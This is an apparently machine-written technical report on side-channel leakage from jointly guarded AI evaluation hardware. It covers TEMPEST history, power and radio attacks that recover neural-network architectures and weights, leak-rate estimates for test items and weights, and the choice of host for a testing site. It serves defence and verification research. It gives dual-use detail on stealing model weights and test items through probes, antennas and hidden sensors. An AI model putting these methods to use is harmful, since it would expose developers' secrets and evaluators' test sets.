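# Electromagnetic, power and acoustic leakage from jointly guarded AI evaluation hardware

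## Compromising emanations and the shared evaluation site

Compromising emanations are unintended physical signals from working equipment that let an outsider infer something about the data inside it. They can be radio waves, ripples in the supply current, sound or heat. The US military has worried about them, on and off, since the Second World War. The United States and NATO call the subject TEMPEST, a name that also covers the standards that limit such signals. Computer scientists usually use the term "side channel" for a route by which information unintentionally escapes through a physical by-product of computing. In a covert channel, someone deliberately uses equipment or software to vary the radio noise or the power draw in order to carry data out.

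Compromising emanations now matter for testing AI models between rivals. Two states might agree that a powerful model must pass certain tests before release. The model owner will not hand over the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who has them and the architecture can run it. The test owner will not hand over the test items either, since a developer who has seen them can train a model to pass. Several proposals therefore have both sides guard the hardware together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "trusted clusters", small groups of chips that one side supplies and runs while the other controls what leaves the room. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "mutually verified data center". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*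 (2025) discusses building one in a neutral country, and how hard it would be for both sides to trust the chips inside. Nobody has published a measurement of what such a site would leak. The evidence comes from single boards, simulations and eighty years of leakage problems with other machines.

### A rack under two guards

In one possible test, a rack of AI accelerators, processors built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, stands in a locked room. An engineer from the model owner loads the model's weights from an encrypted drive, and one from the test owner loads a few thousand test items. Two guards, one from each side, watch the rack and each other. Neither can open the rack alone, an arrangement called shared custody. The host, who may be one of the two parties or a neutral third, supplies the building, electricity and cooling. After the model has run for some hours, the parties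 take an agreed score out of the room and watch the drives being shredded.

The guards can stop people from touching or probing the rack, but not from measuring the current it draws through the host's cables or the fields that pass through the host's walls. The host's electricians have good reason to be near both. In a footnote, Baker and colleagues acknowledge that information can escape through wires and electromagnetic waves. They suggest that someone the model's owner trusts should manage an outer room and block these leaks, perhaps with a large Faraday cage, a conducting enclosure that holds radio waves in. That works well enough when only one party has secrets, but in the scene above both parties have them, and the outer room belongs to the host.

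### Why computing leaks

A chip computes by switching transistors. Each time one switches, charge flows onto or off its gate, which uses power and produces electromagnetic radiation. The number of transistors that switch depends partly on the data. *Introduction to differential power analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of an adder, in which more transistors may switch when adding the hexadecimal bytes A7 and B9 than when adding 01 and 00. So the supply current varies with the instruction and, more faintly, with the numbers being processed.

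That current runs through wiring that has some resistance and inductance, so the voltage dips a little at each surge and the ripple travels back towards the power supply. A long straight wire carrying a current I has a magnetic field of I/(2πr) at a distance r, so the field tracks the current. Kuhn's *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* explains that a conductor emits a brief impulse when a current in it switches on or off, and that an impulse one nanosecond long spreads most of its energy over all radio frequencies up to about 1 GHz. The ripple also flexes ceramic capacitors, and the changing magnetic force pulls on coil windings, so the board vibrates in step with its load.

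How strongly a cable radiates depends a great deal on where its current returns. *Compromising emanations* (Kuhn, 2003) gives formulas that allow a rough comparison for a metre of cable carrying ten microamperes at 30 MHz. If the current returns through a second wire a millimetre away, the two fields nearly cancel, leaving about 0.04 microvolts per metre at a distance of three metres. If it returns through the building's earth instead, the field at that distance is about 126 microvolts per metre, some three thousand times stronger. Careful board design deals with the first case. Stray currents, as in the second, are more troublesome and are hard to predict without measuring them.

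Distance affects both the kind of signal an eavesdropper can pick up and its strength. Close to the source, in the near field, the fields come from local currents and charges, so a small probe can distinguish one part of a chip from another. These fields weaken quickly, and that of a small current loop falls with the cube of the distance. In the far field only a radiated wave remains, and its amplitude falls in inverse proportion to distance. For a small source, the transition occurs at roughly a sixth of a wavelength, or about 5 cm at 1 GHz and 48 m at 1 MHz.

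Much of the interesting signal from AI hardware is at far lower frequencies than that. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe round the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 accelerator and found that the signal from AI work lay mostly below about 20 kHz. At that frequency the changeover from near field to far field is more than two kilometres away, so the whole building and its car park are in the near field, and the natural way to pick up the signal at any distance is through a wire. From five-second recordings they could distinguish training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, on models that were not in their classifier's training data. They intend the method for inspectors who do not trust an operator's software, but a curious host could use the same probe to eavesdrop.

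A language model runs in two phases that load the chip differently. In the first, prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once, in a burst of large matrix multiplications that keeps the arithmetic units busy. In the second, decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The chip has to fetch weights from memory again for every new token, so memory speed tends to limit how fast decode runs. Even a low-resolution recording of the current might therefore show where the prompt ends and how long the answer is.

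### From cipher machines to smart cards

During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy enciphered teletype messages with a Bell Telephone mixing device, the 131-B2. While one was being tested in a Bell laboratory, a researcher noticed that a spike appeared on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the room each time the machine stepped. These spikes revealed the plain text. *TEMPEST* (Friedman, 1972), an article written inside the National Security Agency (NSA), describes the discovery. *The Discovery of TEMPEST* (Schneier, 2009) pointed readers to the article after the agency declassified it.

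The Army's Signal Corps did not believe that anyone could exploit such small signals in the field, and told Bell to prove it. Bell's engineers set up in a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet from a working cipher centre, and recorded for an hour. Three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the plain text. Bell then proposed shielding the machine against radiation, filtering its lines, and masking the signal with others. It built a modified machine with the first two, but the Signal Corps turned it down because it was so thoroughly encased that it overheated and was very hard to maintain. Commanders instead received a warning and advice to control a zone about 100 feet across. The conflict between sealing a machine and cooling it is worse now, because a rack of accelerators gives off tens of kilowatts of heat or more.

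The problem was then forgotten until 1951, when the CIA, experimenting with the same mixer, read plain text a quarter of a mile down the signal line. This time the government's cryptologists also tested their other cipher machines and found that all of them radiated. On machines with rotors, the voltage on the power line fluctuated with the number of rotors moving. Filters worked fairly well against leakage along the wires but did not stop the radiation. New rules required stations to keep a clear zone of 200 feet, run at least ten teletypes at once, or obtain a waiver. Friedman admits that the 200 feet was arbitrary and was about the most that stations could manage. Engineers also tried a fix that people still try in various forms, changing the teletypes so that all relays operated together and produced one spike per character instead of five. Analysts could still read the text because the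 height of the spike varied with the character.

Van Eck's 1985 paper, *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units*, brought the problem into the open literature. It showed that an ordinary television set with about $15 of added electronics could reconstruct the picture on someone else's computer screen. Reception worked at about 50 metres for units in plastic cases and about 10 metres for units in metal ones. Van Eck estimated that better antennas and tuning would extend these ranges to a kilometre and 200 metres, respectively. None of the tested screens exceeded the proposed limits on radio interference, but those limits are meant to protect radio reception, and a machine that meets them can still leak information. Van Eck also singled out the mains cable as a striking example of a circuit that radiates signals it was never meant to carry.

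Earlier attacks had reconstructed pictures from radio emissions, but in *Differential Power Analysis* (1999), Kocher, Jaffe and Jun recovered encryption keys from power consumption. They put a small resistor in the supply line of a smart card and recorded the current while the card encrypted. A single bit changed the current by about 40 microamperes, several times less than the ordinary variation at that moment. They still recovered the whole key by guessing a few bits, predicting their effect and checking the prediction against a thousand or more recordings. This method is related to what later writers call correlation analysis, and it worked on almost 50 different products.

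Researchers have since applied the method to neural networks. *SoK* (Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, 2024) sorts the targets into inputs, architecture and parameters. At a shared site, the inputs are the test items, and the architecture and parameters are the model owner's secrets. The attacks surveyed generally assume that the attacker can get close to an unprotected device and has an identical one to practise on. Shared custody removes the close access, but either party can usually buy the same accelerator for practice. The size of the secret is a more serious obstacle. A neural network may have billions of parameters that leak differently from layer to layer, according to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025), while the smart cards held a 56-bit key.

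### Noise, capacity and averaging

Whether any of this works at a given spot depends on the signal-to-noise ratio there, which is the power of the wanted signal divided by the power of everything else the receiver picks up. Engineers express such ratios in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power. At 0 dB the signal and noise are equal, and Kuhn puts the threshold of legibility for text on a screen at around 10 dB. A reduction of 60 dB cuts power by a factor of a million. Field strength and voltage are proportional to the square root of power, so the same reduction cuts them by a factor of a thousand.

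The Shannon–Hartley formula turns this ratio into a ceiling on information:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the channel capacity in bits per second, B the bandwidth in hertz, and S/N the signal-to-noise ratio as a plain number, not in decibels. If a signal occupies 20 kHz and arrives exactly as strong as the noise, S/N is 1 and the capacity is 20,000 bits per second. A filter that removes 20 dB of the signal but none of the noise lowers S/N to 0.01 and the capacity to about 287 bits per second, or some 3 megabytes a day. That is enough for several thousand short test items, but only a minute fraction of the weights of a large model, which run to hundreds of gigabytes.

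Once the signal is well below the noise, capacity is nearly proportional to S/N, so each further 10 dB of attenuation divides it by about ten. When the signal is strong, 10 dB reduces capacity by a much smaller factor. The formula assumes plain random noise and the best possible coding. Accidental emanations aren't coded for a listener, so an eavesdropper will normally get far less than C from them. Malicious software that deliberately modulates the emissions could come much closer to C. Kuhn found in a partly declassified document that the NSA has had a code word, TEAPOT, for the study of such intentional emanations.

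An eavesdropper who can record the same event many times can recover a signal from noise. Adding N correctly aligned recordings increases the signal's amplitude N-fold and its power N²-fold, but increases the power of independent noise only N-fold, so the signal-to-noise ratio improves by a factor of N, or 10 log₁₀ N decibels. The 4,000 smart-card recordings that Kocher and colleagues published in 2011 show the effect. The average reading was 116.9 units when a particular bit inside the calculation was 1, and 121.9 when it was 0. Single readings scattered by about ten units, which makes any one of them nearly useless. Averaging some 2,000 readings of each kind reduces the uncertainty of each average to less than a quarter of a unit, which makes the five-unit gap unmistakable.

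Averaging does not beat the Shannon–Hartley limit, because N repetitions take N times as long. It also needs accurate timing, so clock drift limits N in practice. At a shared site, repetition helps an attacker far more with the model's weights than with the test items. Undoing 60 dB of shielding takes a million repetitions, and a model that produces 100 tokens a second works through its weights that many times in under three hours. The inputs differ each time, however, so plain averaging is not enough and the attacker needs something closer to the smart-card method. A test item that runs once gives an eavesdropper one recording. If the test protocol runs the same item a hundred times, the eavesdropper may gain up to 20 dB, at least for the prefill phase, where the computation can repeat exactly.

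### Why encryption does not stop it

Both parties at the site will encrypt what they bring, and they will probably rely on a trusted hardware enclave, a protected part of a processor whose memory the rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot access. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out a strong version of this for accelerators, in which data arrives encrypted, only the accelerator decrypts it, and the accelerator encrypts it again before anything leaves. Someone who taps the cables or controls the host computer then gets only ciphertext.

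Inside the accelerator, however, a multiplier has to work on the actual weight and input, so the switching of its transistors depends on those values. The cipher machines of the 1940s had the same weakness. Although their output was secure, their power lines and radio noise carried the plain text. The same standard also calls for radio shielding, power conditioning and shielded racks around the systems that hold weights. Homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted numbers, would keep the plain values out of the circuits but require far more computation.

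Enclaves also have more ordinary flaws. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities for 2024 in its own and AMD's enclave technologies. Manufacturers can patch many of these, but even an enclave without such flaws would draw a current that depends on the data it processes.

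## What remains exposed when another party supplies the building

The two guards control one room. The rack's emissions leave it through cables, pipes, walls and air, and they usually lose detail as they travel, so an eavesdropper wants to be as close as possible. The fullest list of these routes is in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The list includes radio waves, power cables, cooling water and tunnels under the floor. How close an eavesdropper can get depends partly on the guards and partly on the host.

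### From the chip to the fence

The best place for a probe is directly on top of the chip. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) held one over the bare silicon of a small Nvidia processor and recovered the weights of one layer of a tiny network. On a data-centre accelerator, an attacker would first have to remove the cooling and then keep the chip from overheating, which two guards would be very unlikely to allow.

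The next exposed point is the power cable to the board, where Gargiulo and Kulp fitted their current probe. Guards can stop anyone from fitting a probe there too, but accelerators also measure their own power draw. Harack and colleagues warn that these readings, taken a thousand times a second, can carry data out even when the processor's enclave is in use. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, doubt that built-in counters are fine-grained enough to reveal weights. Either way, guards have to watch who logs in to the monitoring system as well as who handles the hardware.

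A rack has its own power strips, fans and coolant pipes, and in a commercial data centre the landlord often meters them remotely. The parties can bring their own rack but can't choose the building's other tenants. Shah and Feldman (2026) point out in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that American and Chinese companies already rent space in the same buildings, sometimes one rack apart, on shared electricity and cooling. The parties would prefer to have no other tenants, but they would then lose the noise that those tenants' machines add to the power supply. That noise can help mask the evaluation hardware's signals, much as a bank of ten teletypes did for a cipher station in the 1950s.

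An antenna in the room might be enough to pick up leaked signals. Horvath and colleagues pointed one at a gaming card from a metre away, through glass, and picked up signals that varied with the weights of a small language model, though they say that exploiting them is not yet practical. Guards would notice an antenna on a stand but might well miss one inside a light fitting or air duct that the host installed. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, proposes sensors that continuously monitor for suspicious radio or sound and send out nothing but an alarm. These could catch a transmitter, but a device that only records emits very little for them to detect.

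Shared custody closes off the chip and the board, and also the rack and the open room if the parties control the fittings, but it does not extend behind the plaster. The host's contractors built the walls and floor, and only they know for certain what is inside. A sensor behind the plaster picks up nearly the same signals as an antenna in the room, and it can stay there for years.

The transformers, switchgear, backup batteries, pumps and chillers are further out. The host's staff have to be there every day and measure the current and water temperature to do their jobs. Signals are blurred by the time they reach this equipment, because power supplies smooth out fast changes and many machines usually share a feed. Harack and colleagues think it infeasible to steal data from aggregate power readings, though such readings can still show how much computing went on and sometimes what kind. Aggregation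 gives less protection at a site with one rack on its own feed, because few machines contribute to the reading.

Beyond the fence, the host state controls the substation, the street and the buildings across it. Radio signals from the hardware are weakest here, but wires can carry a signal well past the perimeter, as the CIA found with a cipher mixer in 1951. Spies from countries outside the agreement can also listen from here.

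### What each party already knows

A trace is of little use to a party that can't interpret it, and each party starts with a different part of what it would need to do so.

To test guesses at a weight by correlation analysis, an attacker has to know the input that the chip multiplies by that weight. Horvath and colleagues explicitly assume this knowledge, and Qaiss and colleagues explain why every stage of the attack depends on it. The attacker works out the first weight from the known inputs, then uses it to calculate the chip's next running sum, which is needed to find the second weight. After finishing a layer, the attacker calculates its outputs, which are the inputs to the next layer. Qaiss and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the architecture. The test owner has the required inputs because it wrote the test items, but the host's electricians and a spy across the street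 do not.

Writing the test questions gives the test owner less of an advantage if the model is wholly proprietary. A language model first converts each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. The conversion table is part of the secret weights, so the test owner knows the words but not the numbers that enter the first multiplication. Horvath and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the victim has fine-tuned a public model, whose embeddings anyone can look up. They also point out that because the embeddings are fixed, an attacker can't feed in numbers chosen to make the attack easier, as is possible with other networks. This limits the test owner too.

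Attacks on test items instead require knowledge of the model. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026), the attacker records a reference device and labels each recording with the token the model produced and the model's internal state at that moment. The attacker then trains a second model on those pairs and uses it on recordings from the victim's device. Making the labels requires a working copy of the model. The model owner has one, can buy the same accelerator, and can run millions of made-up questions on its own premises. Neither the test owner nor a neutral host can do this unless the model under test is close to a public one. Cankaya points out more generally that attackers can test their methods in secret on a replica and use only those that have proved reliable. A model owner who also hosts wouldn't need a replica of the building, because it could rehearse in the actual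 room, on the actual wiring, before the test owner's guards arrive.

All this is an inference from the conditions under which researchers ran their attacks, and none of them had a shared site in mind. Qaiss and colleagues were thinking of cameras, drones and cars, where the attacker owns the device and can take it apart. Still, the inference suggests that each party should worry more about the other than about a stranger with better equipment.

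### How long each secret takes to escape

The MIRI survey argues against trying to stop all leakage, because the defences become much cheaper if the parties can tolerate a few kilobits per second. If 5 kilobits leak per second and every bit is useful to the thief, the number of seconds a secret takes to escape is its size in bits divided by 5,000.

| Secret | Size in bits | Time at 5 kilobits per second |
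|---|---|---|
| 1,000 test items of 300 tokens, 17 bits per token | 5.1 million | 17 minutes |
| Fine-tuning adapter of 50 million 16-bit values | 800 million | about 2 days |
| 70 billion 8-bit weights | 560 billion | about 3.5 years |
| 1 trillion 8-bit weights | 8 trillion | about 51 years |

Seventeen bits can identify one token in a vocabulary of about 131,000. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains on top of an existing model. If the existing model is public, the adapter is the only secret, which is why Horvath and colleagues single it out as a realistic target.

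At this rate, about 22 megabytes of a 70-gigabyte model, or 0.03% of it, would leak during a ten-hour test, but all the test items would leak early in the run. MIRI chose its limit for a different problem, in which the owner of a data centre tries to smuggle data past another country's monitors to run forbidden workloads. The limit makes sense there because a few kilobits per second is nearly useless for training a model across several sites. It also protects weights fairly well, but it gives test items almost no protection.

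Limiting the loss to ten test items out of a thousand over those ten hours would require keeping the leak below about 1.4 bits per second, which is some 3,500 times stricter. If the signal is already well below the noise, meeting this limit takes roughly another 35 dB of attenuation. At 1.4 bits per second, leaking the 70-billion-weight model would take more than twelve thousand years.

These times assume that the thief can use every bit. Nobody listening to ordinary emanations can, so the real times would be longer, perhaps enormously so. But thieves don't always need all the data. Qaiss and colleagues found in simulation that copying a network well enough to match its accuracy takes far fewer recordings than copying its exact weights. Text also compresses well, and a developer who obtains a hundred of a thousand test items may learn enough to guess what the rest are like.

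### Leakage that nobody intends, and signals that somebody sends

Deliberate signalling, which requires altered hardware or software, is much faster than passive leakage from unaltered equipment. MIRI's survey includes one demonstration at about 1 kilobit per second along a power line and another at 100 kilobits per second by radio through 15 cm of concrete. Both needed only malicious software on ordinary hardware. Purpose-built transmitters can reach millions of bits per second through some materials. At 100 kilobits per second, transmitting 70 billion weights would take 65 days, and transmitting the thousand test items would take under a minute.

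It therefore matters who supplied the machines as well as who supplied the building. A model owner that brings the accelerators could have prepared them to send out test items, and a test owner that brings them could have prepared them to send out weights. A host with no access to the machines could still have hidden a sensor in the wall. The sensor would put the eavesdropper a metre from the rack instead of fifty, though it wouldn't make the rack leak more.

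The two kinds of leak also call for different defences. Both MIRI papers assume a "covert adversary", a cryptography term for someone who cheats only if it is unlikely to be noticed. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. The defender can therefore add more inspections and sensors, and the cheat has to get past all of them every time. This approach works well against tampering, because a tampered board or an unexplained transmission is evidence.

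Fear of exposure does much less to prevent passive listening. An inspector could not object to a host recording the current at its own switchgear, since every building has a meter. The host can then take the recording out on a disk with the maintenance logs. Fear of exposure won't deter a host with so little to hide, which leaves physical measures: weakening the signal, masking it with noise, or putting someone from each side in the plant room.

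### Listening devices in Moscow

Governments have already tried to keep secrets in a building that a rival supplied. In 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange sites for new embassies, and a 1972 agreement set the terms of construction. The Soviets would build the U.S. embassy in Moscow, using concrete sections from their own factories. The Los Angeles Times article *Millions Needed to Salvage New U.S. Moscow Embassy* quotes James Schlesinger, the former defence secretary who reviewed the affair in 1987, as calling this a "very substantial opportunity" that no intelligence agency could have resisted.

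Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012) describes how Soviet workers bugged the new US embassy in Moscow during its construction. Work on the chancery, or office building, began in 1979. Between 20 and 30 Americans watched more than 800 Soviet workers, and none watched the factories. The American blueprints labeled the offices by name, so the builders knew which rooms were sensitive. In 1982 an NSA team found the building "honeycombed with insecurities". There were devices at the joints between steel beams, and workers had turned lengths of reinforcing steel into transmitters. They had also thrown loose diodes, wrenches and pipes into the concrete to confuse detectors. American engineers grew suspicious of a nearby church whose lights came on at odd times.

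The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Urges Demolition of U.S. Chancery* reports that State Department officials knew about the bugging from 1979 and that the department's security staff thought they could neutralise it. They were prepared for devices in a building but had not foreseen that the Soviets would use "the structure itself as part of the bugging", as Assistant Secretary Lamb put it in the Heritage Foundation's *The Crisis of Security at State*. Anonymous sources in the Los Angeles Times' *Tiny U.S. Embassy ‘Bugs’ Called Decoys for Big Ones* said that the small devices were there to distract attention from whole prefabricated sections that transmitted. In his statement *Embassy Moscow*, Hyde (1990), the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, similarly said that an eavesdropper may be wise to let the other side find a few sensors, so that it thinks it has found them all.

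The Americans stopped work on the chancery in August 1985, when it was 65% complete. In December 1991 the head of the KGB, Vadim Bakatin, gave the American ambassador the plans for the bugging and some of the devices. The ambassador replied that people would believe Bakatin had handed over three-quarters of the bugs and kept the rest. He was probably right, and the host of an evaluation site would face the same problem, because even a truthful host cannot show that it has disclosed everything. The Americans eventually tore the building down to the sixth floor and built secure floors on top, using cleared workers and materials transported under armed guard. The embassy opened in 2000 and cost more than $370 million.

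*U.S. Bid to 'Bug' Soviet Embassy Told* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) cites an architect of the Soviet complex in Washington, who said the United States had tried the same thing there in 1979, attempting to plant devices in the complex's apartment buildings. The Soviets X-rayed all the chancery's steel the night before it went up, refused concrete from off site, and had about 30 people watching 100 workers. Both countries had good reason to behave but still tried to bug each other's buildings, and the side that watched construction closely did better.

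### The typewriters

The other Moscow case is closer to that of an AI rack, because the equipment belonged to the victims. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), an NSA history, describes how the agency found bugs in sixteen IBM electric typewriters from the Moscow embassy and the Leningrad consulate. Soviet intelligence had most likely installed the bugs while Soviet customs held the machines. The first bugged typewriter arrived in 1976, and the operation lasted about eight years.

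When a typist struck a key, metal parts moved inside the machine. The bug sensed the resulting small magnetic disturbances, identified most of the characters, and sent them by radio to a nearby listening post. The Soviets had in effect put a near-field probe with a transmitter inside the machine, turning a passive leak into a deliberate signal.

Inspectors examined typewriters in 1978 but missed the bugs because they X-rayed the wrong parts. The NSA began looking again only after another country found a Soviet device in its own embassy. In 1984 the agency replaced the electronic equipment at the US embassy in Moscow, shipped about eleven tons of the old machines home and X-rayed them. On 23 July a technician noticed an extra coil in a typewriter's power switch, although many of the agency's staff had expected to find a bug in the cipher equipment. Like an AI accelerator, the typewriters had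 to process secret information unencrypted.

The bugs sent four bits for each character. A typist at 60 words a minute strikes about five keys a second, so the bugs sent about 20 bits per second, 1/250 of the 5 kilobits per second that MIRI would tolerate. Maneki still calls the bugs a lucrative source. At 20 bits per second, a thousand test items would leak in about three days.

The eavesdroppers in Moscow had years to collect typing and speech, which are slow, simple signals. A rack of accelerators does billions of multiplications at once, and a test may finish within a day, so the Moscow cases can't show that a sensor in the wall would recover anything useful from such a rack. They do show how much effort a host may put in, and that joint custody needs to begin before the equipment reaches the room, including any time it spends in customs after crossing the host's border.

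### Who should host

If the model owner hosts the test, its weights stay on its own premises, but the test items are badly exposed. The model owner is the party best able to decode a recording of the test, and it also controls the walls, the plant and the street outside. It may have been running its own model in that room for months. The test owner's guards can protect the drives and the rack but can do little about the switchgear. The test owner would have to assume that the items are no longer secret after one use and would need new ones for the next test.

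If the test owner hosts, the weights are at risk from a party that knows the inputs. The evidence here is more reassuring, because attacks on weights need fine detail that researchers have so far exploited only from very close to the chip, and a large model takes years to leak at a few kilobits per second. Hidden sensors, tampered machines and plain force are bigger worries than a meter in the plant room. Harack and colleagues point out that a host state can always seize the site, and suggest that each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy all the memory in it without asking the other.

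The test owner is therefore the better host if leakage is the only concern. The model owner may still refuse, because nobody can take back stolen weights, whereas a stolen test can be replaced with months of work.

A neutral host knows neither the inputs nor the weights, so it is the party least able to decode the leakage. Harack and colleagues think a neutral state might be one of the best hosts. But a bribed technician can copy a day of current readings and pass them to the model owner, who has the reference recordings. The site is then as leaky as one the model owner hosts, and the test owner doesn't know it. Shah and Feldman say that short-term local contractors often do the routine maintenance in commercial data centres, so an intelligence service might not find this hard. A government that quietly favours one side could pass on the readings without a bribe. Still, a neutral host has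 less reason than a rival to object if both parties want to post people in its plant room, and they should ask.

A jointly built site goes furthest towards bringing the walls and the plant under shared custody. Both sides can watch the concrete go in, which the Americans in Moscow mostly couldn't. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities to protect models from the most advanced states, and says that proven technology is enough to build them today. Those facilities would keep outsiders out, but a joint site also has to keep its two owners' secrets from each other. Harack and colleagues think construction of a mutually verified data centre could start immediately, but that some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution.

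Even a jointly built facility stands in a host country and needs a source of power and water. Maneki records that the Moscow embassy depended on its hosts for water, electricity and heat, and that the Soviets sometimes shut them off. A generator and a closed cooling loop inside the fence, under joint guard, would remove the host's most convenient places to pick up leaked signals. They would also add considerably to the cost, and the generator's fuel would still have to come in through the gate.

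## Radio emission from processors and how far it carries

Joint guards on the generator and the plant room can protect the wiring, but radio needs no wire, so range matters most. A host could use an antenna behind the plaster to pick up a signal that carries two metres, but not one that fades within a centimetre. Researchers have extended the range from millimetres to several metres in about five years, though so far only with single computers.

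### How a clock becomes a carrier

A processor keeps its parts in step with a clock, a voltage that switches on and off at a fixed rate, often billions of times a second. Because the switching is so regular, its radio energy collects at one frequency and its multiples and stands out from random noise. The clock itself holds no secret. But the more circuits it drives at a given moment, the more current flows in time with it, so the emission gets stronger and weaker with the work. AM radio uses the same principle:

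s(t) = A(t) cos(2πft)

Here f is the clock frequency and A(t) is the strength of the emission at time t. A receiver tuned to f discards the cosine and keeps A(t), which changes slowly enough for fairly cheap equipment to record, even if the clock runs at several gigahertz.

Callan, Zajić and Prvulovic (2015), in *FASE*, found a way to pick out such carriers from the thousands of signals that a computer gives off. Their test program alternates between two activities, such as reading from main memory and reading from the cache on the chip, about 43,000 times a second. If memory activity changes the strength of a carrier, two weaker copies appear in the spectrum, 43 kHz above and 43 kHz below it. The copies move when the program alternates at a different rate, which rules out radio stations and unrelated clocks. On the computers they tested, the carriers that responded came from the memory clock,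 the periodic refresh that stops memory from losing its contents, and the voltage regulators, which switch at 200 to 500 kHz and whose emission varies with the power they supply. The processor clock's signal was weak, and its strength did not visibly change with the program's activity.

Graphics cards behave similarly. In *Graphics Peeping Unit*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested six cards from Nvidia and AMD. They could barely detect the core clock, which times the arithmetic, but the memory clock's signal often carried past 6 metres, as far as their office let them measure. From that distance they could tell which of 50 websites a computer was opening, with up to 93.2% accuracy. Horvath and colleagues also found the memory signal much stronger than the core signal on their gaming card, but they tuned to the core clock because they wanted to recover the model's weights.

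The difference in strength probably comes from the wiring. On a gaming card, the wires between the processor and its memory chips run for centimetres across the board, a fair fraction of a wavelength at these frequencies, so they make passable antennas. The core clock's wires stay inside the chip and their return currents flow close by, so they radiate less.

The difference in detail comes from what each clock drives. The memory signal travels well, but it follows the total amount of data being moved, which at any instant includes a great many numbers. It therefore reflects the shape of the computation and can show where one layer of a network ends and the next begins. The running sums that a weight thief needs are inside the core, in step with the core clock, and the core's signal is much harder to pick up.

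To meet legal limits on radio interference, manufacturers vary the memory clock's frequency in a cycle that repeats some 30,000 times a second. This spreads the energy over several megahertz but leaves the total about the same, and Zhan and colleagues were able to recombine the spread energy.

### From millimetres to metres

Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, held a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of a graphics card's power cable. At that range the sensor picks up the magnetic field of the supply current, not a radio wave. The current drops sharply whenever the card finishes one step of a network and waits to start the next, so a recording divides into segments. A classifier trained on 500 known networks labelled the segments by type, and further models estimated the size of each layer. An optimiser then adjusted the sizes so that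 each layer's output fitted the next layer's input.

The method recovered the exact sequence of steps for 40 of 64 random test networks. It also worked on ResNet-101, an image-recognition network with about a hundred layers. The size of the inputs affected the signal, but their values did not. One of the cards, the Titan V, uses the same chip as Nvidia's V100 data-centre accelerator, so in that respect this older experiment is closer to an evaluation rack than the later ones.

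In *CLAIRVOYANCE* (2022), Liang, Zhan and colleagues recorded emissions through the air rather than at the cable. They tuned a software-controlled radio to 1.7 GHz, one-eighth of the rate at which an Nvidia RTX 2080 exchanges data with its memory. They recorded from 2 metres away, first unobstructed and then through a 16 cm drywall partition. They showed results for two image-recognition networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, whose layers they identified by eye.

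Large layers were easy to recognise, and their duration indicated their size. A convolution, a layer that slides small filters over an image, lasted about 14,000 samples with 32 filters, 27,000 with 64 and 53,000 with 128. Brief layers were hard to tell apart, and very small images produced no usable pattern. Liang and colleagues call these results preliminary, give no overall accuracy, and say the method cannot recover weights.

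In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, presented in February 2026, Xiao, Feng and colleagues automated the reading and made it work on networks the attacker had never seen. Their system, ModelSpy, uses an antenna and a radio that fit in a backpack. Labelled radio recordings are slow to collect, so they first trained ModelSpy on 2,300 architectures using logs of memory traffic, which follow much the same pattern as the radio signal. They then fine-tuned it on radio recordings from another 260 architectures and tested it on 260 more, using five Nvidia gaming cards. The networks had 2 to 152 layers. Many were for image recognition, but some were transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

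ModelSpy's headline accuracy of 97.6%, measured at a distance of 1 metre, is the share of moments in the recording that it assigned to the right type of layer, so layers that run longer dominate the figure. The error is larger when measured by layer. Correcting the recovered sequence took edits amounting to 14% of the layers on average, and 20% for ResNet-101. ModelSpy also got 94.0% of layer settings, such as filter sizes, right.

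Xiao and colleagues tested the effects of distance and walls using one card, an RTX 3060 Ti. Wood, glass and concrete walls each reduced accuracy in labelling layers by about one percentage point. Accuracy was about 87% at 5 metres but 42% at 7 metres. They put the working range at up to 6 metres.

In open space, moving from 5 to 7 metres weakens a radio signal by only 3 dB. ModelSpy's accuracy halved over that distance, which suggests that it was working close to its limit and that a modest extra loss would have stopped it. But an eavesdropper can make up for that loss with a better antenna. In a preliminary trial with a parabolic dish, ModelSpy worked from more than 10 metres.

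Ordinary walls do little to block the signal. Zhan and colleagues measured a loss of at most 1.3 dB through 15 cm of plaster and 4 to 9 dB through a similar thickness of concrete. If the rack were a single gaming card, an antenna that the host had hidden in the wall a metre or two away would be well within range. Metal blocks far more, and Horvath and colleagues expect metal shielding to solve the problem at a distance.

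### What an architecture is worth

A network's architecture is the types, sizes and order of its layers. It doesn't include the weights, so someone who steals a language model's architecture still has to train the model, which is most of the cost. Maia et al. and Xiao et al. both rebuilt image-recognition networks from their recordings and trained them on the same data as the originals. The copies performed about as well. But both groups used a small public collection of images, and a rival doesn't have a leading developer's training data.

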